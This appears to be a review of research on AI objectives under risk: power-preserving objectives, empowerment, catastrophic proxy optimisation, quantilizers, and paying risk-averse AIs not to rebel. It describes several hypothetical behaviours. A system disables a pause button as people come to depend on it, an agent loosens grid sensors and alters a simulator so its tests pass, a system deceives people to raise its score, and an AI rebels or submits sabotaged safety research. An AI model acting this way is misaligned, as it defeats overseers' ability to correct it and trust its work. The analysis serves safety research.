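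Even when the system ranks Hold first, it won't always choose it. With the first column's scores and β = 5, it would choose Hold 89% of the time, Cautious 11%, and Bold about once in four million choices. With β = 1, it would choose Bold about 3% of the time. If the only alternative to Hold were certain collapse, the system would still choose collapse about once in a thousand decisions at β = 1, and about once in 10^15 at β = 5. Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem in an example where some switches destroy the world. They suggest that the system could plan as if it will make frequent mistakes, but use a larger β when it acts.

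The limit on risk also falls steeply as people have more bits, from 12.5% at 3 bits to about one in a billion at 30 bits. A person only has to be able to settle 30 independent yes-or-no matters to have 30 bits, so for realistic numbers of goals, the objective could be almost as strict as maximin.

Unlike maximin, this objective still distinguishes between options when all of them carry some risk. If Hold had a 10% background risk of collapse, an option with a 9% risk would rank above it, and no gain could justify raising the risk above about 10.1%. Most of the score would come from the chance of avoiding collapse. Doubling everyone's reachable goals from 1,024 to 2,048 would raise the score only as much as lowering the chance of collapse by about 0.044 percentage points.

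If collapse is permanent and immediate, adding later periods doesn't change the limit, because discounting reduces future losses and gains equally. But a delayed collapse counts for less. If the gain comes immediately and the collapse would come 100 steps later, the limit at 10 bits rises from about 0.1% to 0.27%, with γ_r = 0.99 and the other settings at 1. This is a weakness if people lose their agency gradually, since the gains could arrive long before the loss.

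### Protecting one person's last choice

An average can hide the complete disempowerment of a few people. Heitzig and Potham prove that reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 can't be offset by any gain to k other people who also start with 1 bit, provided that

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

This follows from adding up the penalties. At the start, k + 1 people each contribute 2^(−ξ), for a total of (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). Afterwards, the person without a choice contributes 1 and the others still contribute something, however powerful they become, so the total is above 1. The total must therefore rise if it started at 1 or less.

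With ξ = 1, this protects a person against gains to one other person, but large enough gains to two others would reverse the result. The total penalty starts at 1.5 and falls below that if each of the two ends up with more than 2 bits. The system could therefore take away one person's last choice so that two others could each reach more than four goals instead of two.

Protecting one person against gains to everyone else alive would require a ξ of about 33. With η and ρ still at 1, this would lower the acceptable risk of collapse at 10 bits to 2^(−330), practically zero. The designer could bring this risk back to about 0.1% by lowering η to 1/33, but the system would then do less to even out power over time. A designer therefore can't decide how to treat inequality without also affecting how the system treats collapse.

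### What the system would probably do

Heitzig and Potham work out how the system behaves in small games, and many of the results are what a designer would want. For example, it avoids offering people too many options. It uses a number β_h to model how reliably people pick the option that serves their goal, and the best menu size is about (e^β_h − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β_h = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options. With a longer menu, the harm from mistakes would outweigh the benefit of the extra options.

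The system also asks for confirmation. Suppose a person wants either A or B, gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and has a γ_h of 0.99. If the system acts on the first answer, the person's capability is 0.891. If it asks for one confirmation and starts again when the answers differ, this rises to 0.964. A second confirmation lowers it to 0.958, because the delay reduces capability more than preventing further mistakes raises it. The system therefore asks once and then obeys. In the 2025 version it asked twice, because the calculation left out the time taken by the final, successful round.

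The system also has a reason to make binding promises. People can use a machine better when they know what each button does, so committing to a predictable response raises their power. The proof covers one perfectly rational person and assumes the system can bind itself to a complete plan. In practice, nobody could read a full description of a complicated plan.

The system will usually leave a pause button working, because the button gives people another choice. It will usually disable a button that would destroy the system, because people would permanently lose its help. In one calculation, a person can attain the equivalent of 100 goals with the system running and 90 without it. The system then leaves the pause button on if the chance of a pause at each step is below about one in 11, and it turns off the destroy button unless people are very unlikely to use it.

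Under the same formulas, if the person could attain only 50 goals without the system, the system would leave the pause button on only if the chance of a pause were below about 1%. So the more people depend on the system, the more reason it has to prevent them from pausing it. A corrigible system should not behave like this, because people may most need to stop a system when they depend on it heavily. Heitzig and Potham suggest, but haven't tested, making the system assume that it could break down or turn against people at any time. This would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it too much.

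Another example in the 2025 paper resembles a collapse for one person. The system can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma, which would leave them with 0 bits of power. Having the pill slightly increases their power because they can now choose the coma. If they can otherwise attain 100 goals, the system provides the pill only if the chance of their taking it is below about one in a million at each step. The limit is so strict because the extra option is worth less than one goal.

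The system could also become more powerful than the people it serves. Heitzig and Potham imagine that it opens a series of boxes of switches, and that people can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. It hands over the switches people can use and keeps the rest, because handing those over would only delay opening the next box. It ends up controlling more of the world than people do, although everything it did was meant to increase their power.

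### Comparison with empowerment

An earlier, simpler measure of power is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and later states, meaning the maximum number of bits the actions can reveal about what happens next. If a person has k actions and each leads reliably to a different outcome, empowerment is log₂ k bits, the same value that Heitzig and Potham's measure gives. If the actions make no difference to what happens, empowerment is zero.

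*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants to increase a person's influence over a wide range of future states, without asking what the person wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding assistants. The assistant learns to write only the code that a language model can easily predict, so the programmer can concentrate on design decisions.

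Heitzig and Potham prove that, in a one-step choice with a perfectly rational person and ζ = 1, their measure is at least as large as empowerment. The two differ more when people make mistakes. Empowerment depends on what a person's actions could do at best, so a system that maximised it would offer as many options as possible and would gain nothing by asking for confirmation. Their measure can also combine the power of many people, which standard empowerment cannot.

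Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) show in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* why it matters whose power the system counts. They placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with walls and movable boxes. The assistant tried to help only the user. They measured whether the bystander's actions had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random.

Four kinds of assistant were each tested in 100 random layouts. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the kind. Assistants that inferred the user's goal and pursued it did so in 49% to 96%. The highest figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. Other assistants blocked a passage or left the bystander trapped in a corner that the user never needed to visit.

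Yang and colleagues also tested an objective that adds the user's and bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander, the new one significantly increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also reduced the user's reward. These results support counting everyone affected, but an equally weighted sum could still let a large gain for one person outweigh another's complete loss of power. Heitzig and Potham's formula is meant to limit this.

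### How far the tests go

Heitzig and Potham tested their objective in a grid with one simulated person, one robot and a locked door. The person wanted to reach a square behind the door, but the robot didn't know this and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

The experiment shows that the objective can produce useful help without a stated task. It didn't test the trade between gains and collapse, because nothing in the grid could permanently take away the person's power. It also involved only one person, so it couldn't test the protection for the least powerful. The 2026 paper adds proofs and calculations but leaves larger experiments to later work. It calls for independent researchers to look for failures.

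Some informal evidence comes from an online comment in which Heitzig describes giving a language model agent a version of the formulas as its written instructions. The agent could reason well about the purpose, but it often told people that it was trying to maximise their power, although its instructions were to increase that power, not maximise it. Heitzig doubts that anyone could verify the safety of a system whose decisions come from a trained model, and would prefer to program the decision rule directly.

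### When the model of people is wrong

The score depends on a model of what people would do if they had each possible goal. If that model is too optimistic, the system may predict that people could still correct it when they no longer can. It would then count a real collapse as 10 bits of power instead of 0, and the 0.1% limit would give no protection. Heitzig and Potham worry about this kind of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model.

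A model that underestimates people's judgement causes a different problem, because the system would take choices away from them. If the system estimated β_h at 1 when the true value was 3, its best menu would shrink from 19 options to about two.

The trade also depends on the list of possible goals. Splitting every goal into two equally attainable versions adds 1 bit to everyone's power without changing anything in the world. With the parameters at 1, it also halves the acceptable risk of collapse if collapse still leaves people with 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that no separate list is needed. But the answer would still depend on how finely the model divides the world into states.

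### When false beliefs raise the score

The objective can reward deception even if the model is accurate. In an example from the 2025 paper, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance of attaining their goal. If only one cooperates, that person's chance is 1/3 and the other's is 1. If neither does, each has a 1/6 chance.

When both people have accurate beliefs, one cooperates and the other doesn't. But if the system convinces each that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the total penalty falls from 10 to about 3.6, so the system has a reason to mislead them. Heitzig and Potham say that the higher total might justify the manipulation, but they also suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs about what other people will do. The designer would have to choose the size of that penalty, and a small one would rule out only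 lies that bring small gains.

This is a serious problem for an objective meant to preserve agency. The two people are more likely to get what they want, but the system determines how they behave by controlling what they believe.

### Who counts as human

Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties in deciding who counts as human and in handling changes in population. These could be serious, because the formula for combining people's power adds a penalty for each person, however small, so a birth lowers the score. If the system stopped counting people when they died, a death would raise it. With nobody left to count, the total penalty would be zero and the score infinite, so extinction would be the best possible outcome.

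The system therefore has to keep counting people after they die. The instructions in Heitzig's comment do this by fixing the list of people to count as everyone alive when the system makes its decision. Extinction then leaves everyone on the list with almost no power, so it scores very badly.

But a fixed list leaves out everyone born later. Once the last person on the list has died, a collapse no longer affects the score. Unless people start living much longer, the score would not penalize an action today that took away all human agency in 200 years.

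## What if the AI's objective is wrong?

All the rules for weighing risk use the objective's scores as they are. If collapse gets a good score, a more cautious rule doesn't help and can do harm.

Suppose an AI system manages an economy, and its objective measures only output. While people stay in control, output is 110, with a 5% chance of a recession that lowers it to 60. If the system permanently took over every decision, that would be collapse, but it would score 105 under this objective because output would be a steady 105.

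| Rule | People stay in control | Collapse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 107.5 | 105 | People stay in control |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | 95.6 | 105 | Collapse |
| CVaR at 5% | 60 | 105 | Collapse |
| Maximin | 60 | 105 | Collapse |

The three cautious rules choose collapse because it is predictable. They guard against whatever the objective scores lowest, which here is a recession.

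The same gap exists in language-model training. When Liu and colleagues use CVaR, the "worst" responses are those that a learned reward model scores lowest. A harmful response that the reward model scores highly is not in the tail, so CVaR does nothing about it. Rules for uncertainty about the world don't fix this either if every model in the set uses the same wrong scores. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is a partial exception, since its guarantee covers any unprecedented event and doesn't depend on the reward function being right.

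### When a capable agent pursues a fixed goal

Most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed objective have been harmless. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing such an objective would cause a catastrophe.

In their model, a designer's preferences give every outcome a true reward between −1 and 1. These preferences are too complex to write down, so the designer gives the agent a proxy reward. The proxy might be code, a written constitution or a model trained on people's choices. The agent learns how the world works and then picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy is "consequentialist", meaning it scores outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

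One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most power cuts happen because safety sensors shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the sensors' limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes raise the proxy reward but also the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could fix this fault after noticing it, but there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

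To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues use two reference points that resemble the baseline and orthogonal values of their other paper:

- Contemporary value is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the world or the designer's preferences. A robot with random settings falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little damage.
- Primordial value is the best expected true reward from an agent that knows the world well but maximises a reward function unrelated to the designer's preferences. Such an agent might rearrange the whole world for the sake of an arbitrary pattern.

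Performance is catastrophic if the expected true reward falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two. This differs slightly from collapse, because the definition doesn't include control or permanence.

### How much a designer would have to specify

The main theorem gives a minimum number of bits of information about the designer's preferences that a safe proxy must contain. The argument is easiest to follow when every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Each outcome has a small probability s of being safe, independently of the others, and a probability a of being attainable.

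1. Divide the outcomes at random into 1/a groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one when writing the proxy.
2. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward.
3. For this outcome to be safe with probability V, the proxy must put a safe outcome at the top of a fraction V of the groups, on average.
4. This takes an average of at least D bits per group, and information about one group is no help with any other.

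The proxy therefore needs at least D/a bits, where

D = V × log₂(V/s) + (1 − V) × log₂((1 − V)/(1 − s)).

The general theorem has the same form. V becomes the safety threshold, s becomes the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and a becomes the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome.

If V is 0.5 and s is one in a thousand, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the designer has to supply about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of information about preferences, but an AI company could plausibly collect it.

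Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. They suggest that describing a single outcome for the coding agent, including all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes. If finding a safe outcome takes one terabyte of information, D is about half a terabyte, and the total comes to half a billion terabytes. Whether a safe objective is impractical or just difficult therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

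### The assumptions behind the result

The theorem relies most heavily on the assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes, so that knowing the reward of one outcome tells you nothing about the reward of another. Real preferences aren't independent in this way, since someone who hates one blackout will probably hate a similar one.

A second theorem allows for some generalisation. It assumes that outcomes fall into known classes, that all outcomes in a class have the same reward, and that rewards are independent between classes. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the chance of reaching a class rather than a single outcome. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance could still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

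But this depends on how broad the classes are. Suppose a designer could describe one broad class of safe outcomes that a capable agent could nearly always reach, such as futures in which people can still switch the system off. Then *a* would be close to 1, and the minimum would fall to about *D* bits. A large part of the dispute about AI safety is over whether anyone can describe such a class without leaving a loophole.

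The result also assumes that the designer's preferences are statistically independent of what is attainable, that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the world, and that the agent then maximises it perfectly. One remedy in the paper is to drop the second assumption. An agent that keeps learning what people want can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and take correction as it acts, so the designer has less to specify at the start. This remedy works only while people can still correct the agent.

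Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that today's industrial methods produce. They also note that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the system, so a deployed model isn't explicitly maximising anything. They leave open whether it might still behave as if it were.

### Why limiting capability helps

In this model, a clumsy agent is safe because causing a catastrophe takes skill. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited agent can do some good. They start from the best of the uninformed policies and choose a new mixture of policies that maximises

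λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from the starting mixture).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger λ means more pressure to raise the proxy reward. The theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, states that some proxy and some λ above zero do better than contemporary value, however few bits the designer can supply. The only further condition is that some starting policies may turn out to be better than others.

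With a small λ, the agent mostly chooses among policies that were harmless anyway, and even a crude proxy can improve that choice. But the theorem doesn't show how to find the right λ, and the gain may be very small. Developers already apply similar limits when they keep a language model close to its original version during later training, or stop training early.

### Almost right can still be catastrophic

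*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that accuracy alone can't guarantee that a proxy for human values is safe. In the paper's model, researchers check that an agent's values are close enough to human values and then let its power grow without limit. The agent's values count as catastrophic if this growth always drives human value down to its lowest possible level.

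For example, a railway junction with two switches has four possible settings. People value them at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. An agent could agree with people on the first three but value the crash at 1, and so prefer it to the others. If people consider no setting perfect, a single disagreement can be enough to make an agent's values catastrophic. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and an agent could agree with people on all but one of them and still cause the crash.

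When the possible states of the world form a continuous range, a proxy can meet any standard of accuracy short of perfection and still be catastrophic. The proof adds a very thin upward spike to the human value function at the state humans value least. Random checks would almost never land on the spike, but a powerful enough optimiser would find it.

A third result shows that including human agency in an objective is not enough to protect that agency. Suppose people care about agency and comfort, and the most comfortable future possible would leave them with no agency. Then there is an objective whose score always rises with more agency and with more comfort, but which still ranks that future first because it trades one against the other at the wrong rate.

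These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the proxy with the spike as "not particularly natural". Estimating the likelihood would require knowing how often training produces each possible set of values. Training seems to favour simple functions, which might make thin spikes rare, but this depends on what counts as simple. Marklund and colleagues' conclusion about average performance depends on an assumption about how preferences are distributed across outcomes.

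### Quantilizers

Cross and colleagues recommend designs that don't fully maximize any objective, such as the quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces the quantilizer, an idea from its researcher Jessica Taylor. It describes the problem of an AI system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

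A quantilizer starts from a base policy, such as the things a competent person might do in the same situation. It ranks these actions by the objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by how likely each is under the base policy. With q at 1%, it usually does something a person might have done on an unusually good day.

The safety bound follows in a few lines. Let P(action) be an action's probability under the base policy. The quantilizer keeps only a fraction q of the total probability and scales it up to 1, so it takes any action with probability at most P(action)/q. Let harm(action) be the expected harm from an action, which is zero or more. Then

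expected harm = sum of (quantilizer's probability × harm) ≤ (1/q) × sum of (P × harm).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's. The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is, and the bound holds even if the objective ranks the most harmful actions first.

If the harm is collapse, the expected harm is the probability of collapse. The table gives the highest probability that the bound allows for a single choice.

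| Chance of collapse under the base policy | q = 10% | q = 1% | q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| One in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One in a thousand | 1% | 10% | No guarantee |

Suppose one in a million of the plans a person might propose would cause collapse by mistake, and a flawed objective ranks those plans first. A maximiser would choose one of them every time. A quantilizer with q at 1% would do so one time in 10,000, but over a thousand choices the risk of collapse would still reach 9.5%, as with Vredenburgh's thousand AI systems. With q at 0.1%, each choice would carry a 1 in 1,000 risk, the same as Cautious.

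The bound is useful when the harm is moderate or the base policy is extremely safe. For collapse, the designer needs to know that the base policy's risk is tiny, which no track record can establish. The bound also doesn't help if ordinary human behaviour is itself the danger, as in gradual disempowerment. Raising q makes the system safer but brings it closer to the base policy. The top 1% of human plans also won't contain a cure for a disease if nobody would ever think of one.

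### Making an AI cautious about its own resources

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, starts from the possibility that the AI's goals have turned out wrong. They propose making AI systems averse to risk in their own money and computing power, and then paying them to cooperate, because an AI with a bad goal might otherwise have nothing to lose by rebelling.

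The AI doesn't have to regard collapse as bad. It refrains from rebelling because a wage is more dependable than the gamble of rebellion. The safeguard therefore protects only against collapse that the AI would cause by rebelling. If its employers told it to carry out Bold, it could do so, collect its wage and impose a 2% chance of collapse on everyone.

Thornley and MacAskill recommend constant absolute risk aversion, which is the exponential utility function applied to the AI's wealth w in dollars:

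u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

Utility never rises above 1, however rich the AI becomes. In the main example, α is 0.01, and the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning unlimited resources and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing, so rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The AI also thinks there is only a 51% chance that people would keep a promise to pay it $394. Cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), or about 0.5001, so the AI cooperates. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would demand more than 98% of everything it could win by rebelling in order to cooperate.

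More generally, if the AI puts the chance of payment at p and the chance of a successful rebellion at t, the payment has to exceed

(1/α) × ln(p / (p − t)).

| Chance of payment | Chance of successful rebellion | Payment needed at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | $12 |
| 90% | 50% | $81 |
| 51% | 50% | $394 |
| 90% | 89.9% | $681 |
| 90% | 90% or more | No payment is enough |

If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying far more, to allow for errors and because AI systems may deserve it.

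More risk aversion is not always safer. With risk aversion of α = 0.01, an AI that could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success would still prefer a 51% chance of $394, but with α above about 0.07 it would steal. If α were 10,000 times smaller than 0.01, the necessary payment would be $3.94 million, which might still be affordable for a very capable system.

### Why exponential utility and not Buchak's rule

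If the AI's utility has no upper bound, a large enough prize could still lead it to rebel under Buchak's rule. With r(p) = p², a 50% chance of winning the prize counts for 25% of its value, and a 51% chance of receiving a payment from people counts for about 26% of the payment's value. People would therefore have to offer a payment worth about 96% as much to the AI as the prize.

Another weakness of Buchak's rule is that an AI following it can accept a gamble repeated many times but reject the same gamble offered once. Thousands of copies of one AI might therefore all agree to gamble, even though each would refuse if it considered only its own choice. Exponential utility avoids both this problem and the usual money pumps, so an AI has less reason to abandon it on reflection.

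This kind of caution is also easier to train, because it doesn't depend on the AI's wealth or on other independent risks. Trainers can therefore tell which choice to reward without knowing how much the AI thinks it owns or expects to earn, and the AI doesn't become bolder as its wages accumulate.

### Objections to paying for cooperation

The proposal fails in the last row of the payment table, where an AI is more confident of taking over than of receiving its wages. Such an AI will rebel whatever it is offered. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but expect weaker systems to come first and to be less sure that a takeover would succeed. People could pay those systems to reveal bad goals and to help make their successors safe. This is a reasonable plan for a transitional period, but protection from the most powerful systems then depends on how well that earlier work is done.

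Risk aversion could also remove warning signs. A reckless AI might attempt a rebellion that has little chance of success, and its failure would alert people, whereas a cautious AI might wait until it was nearly certain to win. Paying AIs to disclose their goals could warn people without a rebellion, if the AI trusts the offer and acts on it before a rebellion becomes more likely to succeed than the offer is to be honored.

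Some work is also hard to check. An AI could submit safety research that looks sound but makes a later takeover easier, and still be paid for it. Thornley and MacAskill suggest audits, having another AI criticise the work, and delaying payment until people can judge it. A five-year delay raises the $394 to about $633. These measures work only if the AI thinks payment for good work is more likely than the combined chance of a successful takeover or payment for bad work. If it sees a 50% chance of a successful takeover, and a 30% chance of payment for bad work when the takeover fails, it must put the chance of payment for good work above 65%.

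If the AI's ultimate goal is human welfare, its risk aversion about resources could also carry over to welfare, and it might refuse useful instructions because of a tiny risk of disaster. Thornley and MacAskill even consider that it might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse, much as Pettigrew's cautious donor favours early extinction. They therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of simply maximising welfare.

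### Training results

Developers can safely train an AI only on small gambles, but attempting a takeover would be an enormous one. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution learned on small gambles carries over to large ones. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on hypothetical gambles with prizes of up to $100, and then offered it astronomically large ones. Before training, the model chose the safe option about 2% of the time. After training on worked examples, it did so about 70% of the time, and other methods reached 52% and 39%. The best versions still took the risky option in about a third of cases.

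Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, 2026) trained models using a written description of a risk-averse character instead of worked examples. A copy of the model given the description guided the training of a copy without it. They tried this on two Qwen and two Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. On the original test, the Gemma models took on the character much more fully than the Qwen models.

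The results changed when Dhoot and colleagues altered the form of the test, for example by requiring the model to act through a software tool or describing the odds in words. The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models then made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on examples. On the Gemma models, training on examples worked at least as well. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down every favourable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

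Descriptions such as "I am risk-averse" worked better on all four models than instructions for particular situations. But all four also became more inclined toward immediate rewards. If a real system did the same, delayed payment for hard-to-check work would cost more. At a discount rate of 50% a year instead of 10%, the $633 would rise to nearly $3,000.
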